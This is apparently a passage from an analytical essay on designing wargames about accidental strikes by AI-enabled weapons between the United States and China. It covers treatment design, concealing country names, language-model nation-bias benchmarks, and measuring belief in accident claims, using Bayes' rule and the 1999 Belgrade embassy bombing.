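Two versions of each fact make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the game, or six teams per version if the researchers divided the 48 evenly. Six teams are far too few for a useful comparison, but the researchers can use all 48 to study each treatment. To study accuracy, for example, they compare the 24 teams that had the more accurate weapon with the 24 that had the less accurate one. Training and China's posture vary equally within both groups, so their effects should roughly cancel out. Even then, when about half the teams choose an order, the two groups must differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

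Move two begins after "hundreds of incidents". If the system made one assessment in each of 300 incidents, it would make 3 to 15 mistakes at 95–99% accuracy and 45 to 90 at 70–85%. The accuracy figures do not distinguish missed attacks, which endanger American sailors, from false alarms, which endanger Chinese sailors.

Players also can't tell from them how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 300 boats approach and only three mean to attack. A system that judges 95% of each kind correctly will flag about three attackers and 15 harmless boats, so about five out of six alarms are false. A player who hears "95% accurate" may well assume that 95% of the flagged boats are dangerous.

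The less accurate version may also be hard to believe, because its players read that the weapon passed all its tests and then that it misjudges up to three threats in ten. Some may have discounted the figure, which could be one reason stated accuracy had no detectable effect on the teams' choices.

The training treatment changes both the crew's training and the weapon's safety evaluation, which is more demanding in the version with the better-trained crew. If teams had been more willing to use the weapon in that version, the researchers could not have said whether the players trusted the crew or the weapon. To isolate the effect of training, a designer would have to keep the weapon's test history the same in both versions.

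### The scripted accident

Move two opens three days later. The president has used the weapon regardless of what the team recommended. A US destroyer connected to the AI-enabled system has fired on militia boats near the carrier group and caused heavy Chinese casualties. People on Chinese social media call the dead fishermen heroes and want their government to punish the United States. America's allies keep quiet while they wait for Washington's response.

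The scripted accident is the same for every team, so cautious and bold teams alike must respond to the deaths. In a more natural design, the weapon would misfire only for teams that chose auto-fire. If ten of the 48 did so, only those ten would have an accident to deal with. They would probably be among the boldest teams, so researchers would learn little from their responses about how the rest would react.

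The misfire on the third day is scripted, so it is not evidence of how likely an accident is or how soon a real system would fail. The script also overrides the team's advice on whether to use the weapon at all, although the researchers still have a record of that advice.

Teams also gain nothing by being cautious. A team that insisted on full human control faces the same deaths as one that chose auto-fire, and it never learns whether its advice would have prevented them. Its members may also feel less responsible than real officials who had recommended the weapon, and so find it easier to admit fault. The researchers can compare the teams that the president overruled with the others, but the teams' own choices determined those groups, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

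In the George Mason game, by contrast, the organisers assumed that the president adopted whatever the committee recommended, and staff members playing China responded live. Jaffer and Jones describe two committees, one human and one played by a language model. China backed down against the human committee but invaded the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu against the language model. The committees' decisions affected China's response, but with only one game of each kind, nobody could tell which decisions led to the different outcomes. Jaffer and Jones mention no AI-enabled weapon or misfire, so the game can be compared with Hoover's format but not with Hoover's findings about accidents.

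Lamparth and colleagues report telling all the teams that the weapon had not performed as intended, but their published script for move two does not explain what went wrong or which setting the weapon was on. One player may picture an officer approving a bad target while another pictures software acting alone, and they may then disagree about whom to blame and what to tell Beijing. The script is vague because one account of the accident has to suit teams that gave different orders. A simple remedy would be to tell everyone which setting the president chose.

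AI can also start a crisis without a misfire. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a language model.

### China's reaction and the team's reply

The script then gives each team one of two Chinese reactions. In the first, American intelligence learns of a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification. China declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and asserts control over all flights to and from the island. In the second, China condemns the shooting but calls for calm. It announces live-fire exercises, and American intelligence sees no new deployments.

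China's posture was the only one of the three treatments with a detectable effect on the human teams. But its two versions differ in both what China wants and what it does. A team that responds more forcefully to the first version may be reacting to the speech or to the control of the airspace, and separating those effects would require another version with only one of them. Players also learn Xi's intentions from the secret speech, whereas inadvertent escalation often begins when leaders guess wrong about an adversary's intentions.

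The status quo version contradicts itself. In one line, Chinese maritime forces continue to operate close to the carrier group, but in another, the militia and coast guard have withdrawn from its vicinity. Teams that took different lines as true were in effect responding to different situations.

After discussing the news, the team writes a response plan and ticks any actions it wants to take. Under military action, it can choose to preserve the status quo or deter, to attack, or to defend. The other choices are:

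- calling up reserves or starting a draft
- increasing defence production
- diplomacy
- economic punishment or incentives
- special, information or cyber operations
- foreign or domestic intelligence work

Players have no box to tick for admitting the mistake, offering compensation, proposing a joint investigation or switching off the weapon. A designer studying how accidents escalate would most want to count these responses separately. A team could do most of them under "diplomacy", but a team sending an ultimatum could tick the same box. Players can also choose a draft or a rise in factory output, though these could achieve very little within the week they are planning for.

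### Playing the Chinese side

Hoover has since run the game with the roles reversed. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes a session in Washington in autumn 2025 in which political staffers and China specialists played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission advising Xi. The background is much the same, with an American arms package for Taiwan, Chinese exercises and shots at an American helicopter. This time, a Chinese naval commander asks to turn on a system that coordinates the ships' defences. The system has reached 95% accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat.

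*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI*, a Lawfare podcast (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), gives more detail about the choices. Players first decided whether to switch the system on, and then whether to let it fire by itself or require a human order. Asking two questions in sequence avoids the overlap in the American list and gives players a clear way to refuse the weapon. Keating's group turned the system on and kept a human in the loop, as did the other groups that used it.

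A few days later, the system malfunctioned anyway, firing on a US vessel and killing Americans. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. The players had to manage an accident caused by their own side's weapon, as in the American version, while facing an opponent who seemed to be exploiting it.

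The script should specify how the weapon misfired when a person had to give the final order. Either it fired without an order, or an operator approved a target that the software had misidentified. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed the authority it has been given. By that standard, a weapon that fires without an order was never under meaningful human control, even if its setting was called "human in the loop". If an operator approved the wrong target, the setting worked as designed and the person's judgement failed. The Patriot crews' trust in their software makes this second explanation easy to believe. Players might respond to the first failure by taking the system out of service and to the second by retraining the crews.

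Reversing the roles is useful as a check on whether people treat a misfire differently when the weapon belongs to another country. The two versions would need matching accuracy figures, casualties and choices. The reversal does not show how Chinese leaders would behave, because players in Washington rely on their own ideas of Beijing. Jaffer and Jones raise a similar concern about the Americans who played China in their game.

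Playing different versions of the scenario at different times can also distort comparisons between them. Keating reports that the weapon seemed futuristic when Schneider began these games, but that the game has lately "felt a little bit less like science fiction" to Schneider. Players in 2023 and 2025 could read the same description and imagine very different machines. Running every version throughout the series, instead of finishing one before starting the next, keeps such changes from looking like treatment effects.

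Designers can catch many wording problems by showing a draft to a few people with backgrounds similar to the players'. If most of these readers correctly guess what the organisers hope to find, the briefing probably favours one answer. Designers can find overlapping orders by asking the readers what each order would allow a ship's captain to do, and missing ones by leaving a blank line for other orders. They should make any changes before the first recorded session.

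## Concealing which countries are in the game

Players in the Hoover Institution's game know from the start that they are advising an American president about China and Taiwan. Other designers use label concealment, replacing the names of real countries with invented or neutral ones.

One such game took place in a Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials from the United States and China. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes a former senior US official who took part. In one role-play, a weapon hit a plane and killed the other country's pilot, and part of the exercise was to prove that an algorithm was to blame. The organisers called the two countries "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". The players almost certainly knew which countries were meant, since they were Americans and Chinese who had met to discuss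 military AI. The names may still have helped, because some of the reasons for concealment do not depend on players being fooled.

### Reasons to hide the names

One of those reasons is candour. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that Track II talks are meant to allow open discussions that governments might not manage officially. But he also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. An officer who predicts at such a meeting that their own navy would shoot back has revealed something about how it might act, whereas an officer who makes the same prediction about Green-Land can claim to have been playing a part.

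Concealment also makes a game look less like a rehearsal for a real war. A leaked report that American officials had practised firing on Chinese ships could cause a small crisis, but a report about Green-Land is easier to explain. The fictional name helps even if everyone can guess which country it stands for, because neither government has to respond to a guess.

The scientific reason does require players not to know which countries are in the game, or at least not to think about it. People tend to explain an adversary's harmful act by hostile intent and their own by circumstance, a habit called attribution bias. A player who already distrusts Beijing may decide that a Chinese misfire was an attack before reading how it happened. If nearly every team would retaliate against China whatever was in the briefing, the game cannot show whether, say, having a human operator makes an accident more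 or less forgivable.

### Reasons to keep them

Real names let experts use what they know. A China specialist has studied how Beijing makes decisions and what it has said about Taiwan, but has no such knowledge of a country given a made-up name like Green-Land. Without that knowledge, players may "fill in the blanks", as Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues put it in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2022). If one player imagines China and another imagines Iran, they are no longer playing the same game, and the designer may never find out.

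The game may also be meant to study distrust. Whether an accident leads to war depends largely on whether the other government believes it was an accident, and decades of suspicion between Washington and Beijing affect that belief. A game that removed the suspicion could provide a useful baseline for how two governments with no shared history handle a misfire, but it would be a poor guide to how the United States and China would handle one in the Taiwan Strait.

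The choice therefore depends on how general a claim the designer wants to make. Brutger and colleagues give the example of research on whether a state's past behaviour earns it a reputation for resolve. A researcher studying states in general has reason to leave the country unnamed, but one studying Iran has to name it. Similarly, a designer might conceal the names to study how people react to autonomous weapons in general, and keep them to study a crisis over Taiwan.

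### Methods, from weakest to strongest

Replacing country names with colours is the simplest disguise and the weakest. In American and NATO games, Blue is usually the home side and Red the enemy, while the Chinese armed forces use the colours the other way round. In a mixed group, "Red fires on Blue" would therefore suggest to one half that the enemy started it and to the other half that their own side did. The Track II organisers avoided Red, though some Americans may still have thought of Blue-Land as home. Colours also leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. If Blue has a carrier group off an island that Red claims as its own, players will quickly work out where it is.

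Invented names at least avoid the military colour code. Political scientists have asked people about conflicts involving "Malaguay", "Westria" and "Gorendy". But a made-up name can still sound as if it comes from a particular place. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested this on language models with eight invented countries, four of which had names that hinted at a language or culture. Qwen, a Chinese model, rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest (+0.88) and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03). Mistral, a French model, rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. Since neither country exists, the models can only have been reacting to the sound of the names. Human players may well pick up the same hints. A designer can check by showing candidate names to people outside the project and asking where they think each country is.

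A more thorough disguise also changes the geography and the forces. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) invented six nations, loosely modelled on real ones, for a simulation played by language models, and altered the details to avoid direct associations. But the timing of the opening strike drew on a published series of Taiwan wargames, so a player who knew that series might recognise the timing.

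The drawback of altering the facts is that the decision may change too. A Taiwan scenario without an island that one side regards as its own territory is no longer about the same dispute. An essay in Lawfare, a national security publication, still warns against using combat games about Taiwan to study political questions such as deterrence and escalation control. It argues that, for those questions, deliberately falsifying some facts offers the best hope of a convincing picture of what leaders would face in wartime. A designer could follow this advice by keeping the real names and changing only the circumstances.

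Swapping roles between nationals can separate the effect of a player's nationality from the effect of the role, though it does not conceal the countries. Americans play the Chinese leadership while Chinese players advise the American president. If Americans playing China distrust Washington's explanation of a misfire as much as Chinese players in the same role do, the distrust probably comes from the role. If the Americans are much more willing to believe it, nationality matters. Hoover's reversed game in Washington put Americans in Chinese roles, but the full comparison also needs Chinese players in both roles. Recruiting them would be difficult, and officials from either country might refuse to play the other.

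The strongest method is to give every team the same account of an accident and choose at random which country's weapon fired. Any systematic difference between the versions must then come from the names. This works only if the story makes sense both ways, a condition Brutger and colleagues call schema consistency. Their example is a country seeking nuclear weapons, which respondents would find hard to believe of Canada and know Russia already has. A collision between American and Chinese ships in the open ocean makes sense with the names swapped, but the Taiwan crisis would have the United States claiming an island off China's coast.

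### What experiments on naming have found

Brutger and colleagues tested whether the name of a country changes the result of an experiment. They surveyed 4,462 people in the spring of 2019, repeating an earlier survey on public support for a nuclear attack. Respondents learned that a conventional attack had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success, and support for using nuclear weapons was higher at 45%. The researchers also randomly varied the target, which was Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay, or an unnamed foreign country. They had chosen Syria, which fitted the story, and Bolivia, which did not, after a pilot study in which people rated the fit of 11 countries.

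Naming the country did not significantly change the size of the effect, even when the country was a poor fit. But respondents who read a long, detailed scenario were less affected by the chance of success than those who read a short one. In a second experiment, about trade deals, 4,491 people read either a bare description or one with extra detail. The extra detail significantly weakened the effect only when it was relevant to the decision. In both experiments, people who read more were worse at remembering the fact the researchers had varied.

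A designer who conceals the countries' names has to give players more background. Players already know roughly what China is, but they need to be told about Green-Land's army, its alliances and its dispute with Blue-Land. With three extra pages to read, they could miss the one line about whether the weapon was on auto-fire.

The result on names is only partly reassuring, because the researchers tested whether names change the difference in results between two versions of a scenario. Names could still raise or lower the results of both versions together, which would matter to a designer who wants to know how often teams retaliate.

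The names of great powers may also matter more. In a third experiment, 4,039 people gave their opinion of an immigration policy that a politician had endorsed. An endorsement from Donald Trump or Joe Biden affected opinions more than one from an invented politician, while the effects of endorsements from two little-known senators did not differ significantly from that of the invented politician's. Brutger and colleagues had expected something like this, since people have stronger attitudes about more prominent actors. To an American official, China is surely closer in prominence to Trump or Biden than to a little-known senator. Survey respondents also answer alone and within minutes, whereas a wargame team has hours in which someone can recognize that the scenario is about Taiwan and tell the others.

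### Testing concealment in a game

Designers can test concealment directly. Suppose that 200 teams play the same scenario, in which an AI-enabled weapon sinks a patrol boat by mistake and the country that lost the boat has to respond. A draw gives 100 teams a version with the United States and China, and the other 100 a version with two invented countries. The forces, casualties, time limits and length of the briefing are identical. The label effect is a simple difference:

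label effect = share of real-name teams that strike back − share of invented-name teams that strike back

If 54 of the real-name teams and 50 of the invented-name teams strike back, the estimated label effect is 4 percentage points. With this many teams, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as about 18 points. The result therefore doesn't show that names hardly matter.

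Before accepting that, the designer needs the answer to a closing question: "Which real countries, if any, did you have in mind while you were playing?" Suppose that 80 of the 100 invented-name teams answer "the United States and China". For those teams the concealment failed, and only 20 teams played without knowing. If the teams that guessed behaved just as they would have done with the real names, about 54% of them struck back, which is roughly 43 teams. That leaves about seven retaliations among the 20 teams that did not guess, or 34%. The effect of really not knowing would then be 54 − 34 = 20 points, five times as large as the label effect. In general:

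effect of not knowing = label effect ÷ (1 − share of invented-name teams that guessed)

The same 4-point difference therefore has very different meanings depending on how many teams guessed.

| Invented-name teams that guessed | Implied effect of not knowing | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | ±15 points |
| 50% | 8 points | ±28 points |
| 80% | 20 points | ±69 points |

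In the last column, where 80% of teams guess the countries correctly, the data are compatible with almost any effect, including a large one in the opposite direction. The experiment has shown only that printing invented names makes little difference when most players recognize the real countries, not that names are unimportant. The remedy is to disguise the countries better, which would cost far less than adding enough teams to make up for so many correct guesses.

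Comparing the teams that guessed with those that did not can mislead, because teams with more regional experts are more likely to guess and may also be more cautious, or more hawkish, for reasons unrelated to the names. The formula avoids this problem because it starts from the two groups that the draw created.

The formula depends on accurate closing answers, which players may not give. Some will work out which countries are involved only when asked, so the knowledge never affected their decisions, and counting them makes the implied effect too large. Others will have guessed early but prefer not to say so. Designers can reduce these errors by asking each player privately, straight after the last decision, and by leaving the question open-ended, since a list containing "United States and China" would suggest the answer. It also helps to ask when the idea occurred to them and what prompted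 it. If half of them mention the island, the designer can change that detail.

Wrong guesses are also worth recording, because they may affect a team's decisions as much as correct ones would. A team that took the invented countries for India and Pakistan brought its associations with those two countries to the game.

Many exercises, apparently including the Track II role-play, have only one version. Without a real-name version, researchers cannot calculate a label effect, but the closing question is still useful. If most players had the United States and China in mind, nobody should present their decisions as free from national feeling. Those decisions may be better evidence about the real rivalry than the labels suggest.

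### Country names and language models

With language models, researchers can test the effect of country names on a scale that no human game could match, because they can run the same scenario thousands of times with different countries in it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and, in many cases, an "Actor B". Filling in real country names produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and must either accept that the matter is settled or send troops into the disputed area. The country pairs included China and Russia, Germany and France, and the United States and Mexico.

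The seven models, all released in 2024, gave different advice to different countries. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used only the scenarios common to all five countries. They ran the commercial models in December 2024, and developers have since replaced all seven.

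*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer releases have since overtaken. The models advised each of the nine nuclear-armed states on how far to escalate. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine. In May 2026, two members of the team had written for CSIS, the think tank where they work, that in the earlier results some models were readier to recommend escalation to Western states. The new results did not divide that way, as France's rate was close to Russia's and China's was just below Britain's. Because the two benchmarks used different models, scenarios and options, they do not show that models now treat the United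 States differently. They do show that the country's name affected the advice in both generations, and that a finding about one set of models and questions may not hold for the next.

It is harder to say whether this is bias, because the models sometimes had sensible reasons to treat countries differently. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Such knowledge resembles an expert's, and concealing the country's name would keep the models from using it. Jensen and colleagues accept that calling a difference a bias requires a neutral reference point, which their benchmark lacks.

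Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, criticise the 2025 benchmark for the same lack and for relying on hypothetical scenarios. Their reference was the UN Security Council's voting record. In one test, four models released in 2024 and 2025 voted as a permanent member on 66 rejected draft resolutions, and the researchers compared these votes with the real ones. In another, the models read resolutions that had passed, were told that a veto had blocked them, and had to name the country responsible. They mostly named Russia. Across all the tests, the models placed China and Russia further towards opposition, and the United States, Britain and France further towards support, than the reference did.

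No comparable record exists for accidents with AI-enabled weapons, so nobody can say how far a model's advice to China after a misfire departs from what China would do. A designer can, however, measure how much the advice depends on the country's name. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of identical conflict scenarios in which the aggressor and the victim changed places. Because a model's answers vary somewhat whatever the names, it also tested control pairs of invented countries and of real countries without a recent conflict. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the control pairs, and the extra unevenness ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 15.

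A designer who tests a draft scenario on a language model should therefore use the same names that the human players will see, and also test a version with an invented pair of names for comparison. The designer should run each version several times, because single answers to the two versions could differ by chance alone. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, the models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time.

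## Testing whether the other side believes it was an accident

The organisers of a game can tell players that a weapon misfired, but a real government that loses a pilot knows only that the pilot is dead and has to judge whether the other side intended the death. American and Chinese experts worked through this problem in the Track II role-play with the invented country names, where one side had to try to prove that an algorithm's error, not an order, had killed the other side's pilot.

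The former senior US official who described the exercise to DefenseScoop said the participants very quickly saw that, with tensions so high between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". People would normally assume that the attack was intentional, the official said, and a country could not prove otherwise unless it had already done an immense amount of work on safety standards and making its technology transparent. The official called this a "big eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now accepted that they would have to go into detail.

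The public evidence for this finding is one anonymous participant's account, with no transcript or count of who believed what. That participant, an official deeply involved in the dialogue, had reason to present it as productive. The article includes no Chinese participant's account of what the Chinese side learned. The participants also seem to have reached their conclusion by discussing how governments would react, rather than by observing a team receive an explanation and reject it. Experts may overestimate how distrustful other people will be.

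Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in China, also warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, because opaque systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack. The warning appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from CISS, which has held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Experts in both countries therefore take the problem seriously, but neither source measures its size.

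### Attribution bias and reasonable suspicion

Attribution bias combines two ideas from psychology. The first is that people give too little weight to circumstances when they explain other people's behaviour. Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967) had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had been assigned a side, they tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written. The second is that people make more allowance for circumstances when they explain their own behaviour.

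The evidence for the second idea is weaker than textbooks once suggested. Bertram Malle (2006) reviewed 173 studies and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. But a difference did appear for negative events and for hypothetical ones. A deadly misfire is negative, and in a wargame it is also hypothetical, so a game might exaggerate the bias.

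The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar ideas to governments. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) proposed that leaders tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how centralised and coordinated their behaviour is. Leaders know how much confusion there is in their own government, but they see only the results of another government's decisions. AI-enabled weapons could make this worse. If several ships run the same software, they could all make the same mistake at the same moment, and to the other side it would look very much like they were following an order.

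Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) argues that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they welcome to its situation. An adversary that stands firm therefore looks resolute, while one that backs down seems to have had no choice. Mercer studied reputations for resolve in the crises before the First World War, so applying his theory to accidents goes beyond his evidence. If the theory does apply, an apology may achieve little, because the victim would see the misfire as proof of hostility and the apology as a response to pressure.

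Suspicion is sometimes reasonable, however. Jervis also argued that people have to interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe, as scientists do. If a government has lied about earlier incidents, or would gain from an attack it could blame on software, its rivals have good reason to doubt its explanation. They are biased only if they would accept the same explanation from their own side, given the same evidence and record.

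### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an explanation should change a reasonable observer's mind. Call a state innocent if its weapon fired by accident and guilty if its leaders ordered the shot. The odds of an accident are the probability that the state is innocent divided by the probability that it is guilty. Then:

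odds after = odds before × (share of innocent states that would offer this evidence ÷ share of guilty states that would offer it)

The following figures are invented. Suppose the victim initially puts the probability of an accident at 50%. Every innocent state would deny having ordered the attack, but so would 90% of guilty ones. A denial therefore multiplies the odds of an accident by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, which raises the probability to only about 53%. Now suppose the state instead offers evidence, such as a detailed record of what the weapon's sensors detected, that 90% of innocent states but only 10% of guilty ones could produce. This multiplies the original odds by nine and raises the probability to 90%.

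| Belief in an accident at the start | After a bare denial | After strong evidence | If the state fails to produce that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 82% | 97% | 31% |

The first row describes a rival with a long history of distrust. This rival reasons as well as the others but still gives a denial almost no credence, so disbelief alone does not prove attribution bias.

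The last column shows how a refusal to release records affects the victim's belief that the incident was an accident. An innocent state may refuse because its records would reveal how its weapon recognises targets, and therefore how to fool it. A victim that expects nearly every innocent state to release its records will see a refusal as a sign of guilt. But if the victim knows that only 30% would, a refusal lowers its belief only from 50% to about 44%. Releasing the records is then also less persuasive, raising belief to 75% instead of 90%.

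A government that boasts of a very reliable weapon may find it harder to convince anyone that the weapon failed. Suppose that 10% of crises involve an accidental shot and another 10% a deliberate one. A victim with no other information should think that an accident is as likely as an attack. If better testing cuts accidents to 1% of crises, total incidents fall by almost half, which is clearly worthwhile. But when a shot does occur, the chance that it was an accident is now only 1 in 11, or 9%, and even the strong evidence raises it to 47%.

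### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States and China have faced this problem before, without AI. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people.

American officials said the intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that officers had used an unsuitable method to locate the office from its street address. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. Several people had checked the target, but they had relied on the same faulty information.

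President Bill Clinton apologised within days, and a senior American diplomat, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing in June to present the findings. The Chinese government called them unconvincing. Its doubt was understandable, since the world's most advanced air force was claiming to have hit an embassy with precision weapons because of an old map. In October, *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. American and British officials denied it.

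After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States took almost six weeks to present the findings of its investigation to Beijing. By then crowds had attacked the US embassy there, and China had suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. In the Hoover game, the players plan for a single week. An investigation that took as long as the Belgrade one would come far too late to influence their first response.

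Even so, China did not retaliate with force. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American diplomatic property. The Belgrade bombing is therefore much stronger evidence for the Track II participants' prediction about disbelief than for the fear that disbelief leads to war. The comparison with the Taiwan Strait is imperfect because the bombing happened thousands of kilometres from China, China's forces were much weaker than they are now, and no Chinese warship was close enough to an American one to shoot back.

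A game should record what a team believes separately from what it does. A team might doubt that the shot was an accident and still hold fire because it fears a war. Another might accept that nobody ordered the shot but strike back anyway, to punish the other side's carelessness or to satisfy an angry public.

### Measuring belief in a game

The Hoover game cannot measure whether the victim believes an explanation, because its teams play the side that fired. A test needs two teams with different information, and could run as follows:

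1. A weapon belonging to one side kills a pilot from the other. The organisers tell only the firing team why it happened.
2. Each member of the victim team privately estimates the probability that the other side's leaders ordered the shot. The team then discusses the incident and records a joint estimate.
3. The firing team decides what to say and what evidence to offer.
4. The victim team makes a second estimate and then chooses its response.
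5. The teams reverse roles and play a different incident, or new teams play the same one with the countries exchanged.

The private estimates in the second step keep one confident speaker from deciding everyone's answer. It also helps to let players answer that a local commander acted alone, which falls between an accident and an order from the top. If Jervis's hypothesis is right, players will give this possibility too little weight.

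Reversing the roles is what separates attribution bias from reasonable suspicion. Imagine that American and Chinese players both take the victim's role in both versions of the incident, with matching evidence. Their average estimates that the shot was deliberate, before any explanation, might look like this:

| Players in the victim's role | A Chinese weapon kills an American pilot | An American weapon kills a Chinese pilot |
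|---|---|---|
| Americans | 70% | 50% |
| Chinese | 55% | 65% |

In this invented example, Americans are 20 points more suspicious when the weapon is Chinese, and Chinese players are 10 points more suspicious when it is American. The average, 15 points, is an estimate of how much players favour their own country. On average, the two groups also rate the Chinese shot as slightly more likely to be deliberate, at 62.5% compared with 57.5% for the American shot. This 5-point difference remains after national loyalties cancel out, so it may reflect something in the scenario or in what both groups know about the two countries.

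If only Americans played, the designer could not tell how much of the 20-point gap came from loyalty and how much from judgement. Americans may trust the US Navy's account partly because they know more about how the navy works, which is not a bias. Players from a third country could provide a rough baseline if no Chinese players are available. The 15 points may understate the bias, since an American who plays a Chinese leader conscientiously will try to set national loyalty aside.

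The change between the first and second estimates shows how much the explanation persuaded the victim team. Designers can compare this change with Bayes' rule by asking the team how often a guilty state would have given the same explanation. A team that starts at 50% and thinks 90% of guilty states would issue the same denial should end near 53%. A fall to 40% would mean the team treated the denial as a sign of guilt, while a rise to 80% would mean it trusted the denial more than its own estimates justify.

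If every shot in the study is an accident, players who believe the accident explanation will always be right, and players who know that the study is about AI accidents will soon guess the answer. The organisers should therefore choose some games at random and tell the firing team in those games that its leaders ordered the shot and that it must conceal this. They can then see whether victims distinguish real accidents from disguised attacks. If victims' belief in an accident averages 45% after real accidents and 43% after disguised attacks, the firing team's explanations contain almost no usable information.

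These games would also replace some of the invented figures in the Bayes example with observed ones, since the designer can count how many guilty teams issue a denial and how many produce convincing records. The firing team must also be free to say nothing, as some language models playing states have done after accidents. To compare kinds of explanation, the organisers could script the messages and assign them at random, so that some victims receive only a denial, others an apology with compensation, and others the sensor records or an offer of a joint investigation.

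### Shared tests and joint investigations

Confidence-building measures are agreed practices, such as hotlines or rules for incidents, meant to reduce the risk that rivals misread each other. Track II participants have discussed measures for military AI that mostly aim to make an honest explanation easier to check.

Shared testing practices could help a state convince the other side that a misfire was an accident. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (CNAS, 2024) lists 22 practices, including testing weapons in conditions as close as possible to real operations, identifying possible catastrophic errors in advance, and publishing parts of the testing process. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed the white paper after nearly two years of Track II talks. After a misfire, an innocent state could use published tests to show that the weapon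 was known to make that kind of mistake. But agreeing on what counts as safe enough may be hard. A former US official told DefenseScoop that a Chinese official at one meeting proposed a "75% safety level" and suggested that this might mean one dead American. The Chinese official may have been joking, but the remark caused a heated argument.

The white paper also recommends that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". The official said that China would probably not let American investigators lead an inquiry into a Chinese accident, and that the United States would probably refuse Chinese investigators. But the two countries could still agree in advance on what an inquiry must cover, and on keeping the weapon out of service until its owner has fixed the fault. Such rules would have been useful after Belgrade, when China had to accept or reject an investigation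 that the Americans had designed and carried out.

Joint standards would work best if they made false evidence harder to produce. For example, a state could publish a digital fingerprint of its sensor records within an hour of the incident and release the records later. Anyone could then check that nobody had altered them in between. The fingerprint would not show that the records were genuine or complete to begin with.

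An investigation takes weeks, so the two sides also need a way to exchange information on the first day. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the CISS collection, proposes a channel meant only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, spreading, or the result of deception by a third party. It would not try to settle blame. The first message would give the time of the incident, the area affected, any signs of deception, how confident the sender is about the cause, and what the sender has done to contain the problem. The receiver can easily check some of this. For instance, if a navy announces that it has switched off a system on every ship, the other side can watch whether those ships behave differently.

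Experts disagree about how much detail is realistic. The American official concluded from the role-play that principles would not help after an accident. Sun Chenghao, also writing in the CISS collection, thinks the two countries should deepen the principles they already share on military questions before moving to substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation, because trust is low and strategic systems are too sensitive for much openness. Sun may be right about what governments will accept, but the Bayes example implies that a shared principle does little to help an accused state, because a guilty state can endorse it as easily as an innocent one.

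Chinese and European experts reached a middle position in four meetings in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which military software misidentifies civilian vessels at sea. Participants worried about gaps in the training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact one another afterwards. They favoured adding measures in phases, beginning with technical reliability and mutual understanding. They also favoured slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement.

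### An agreement on autonomous incidents

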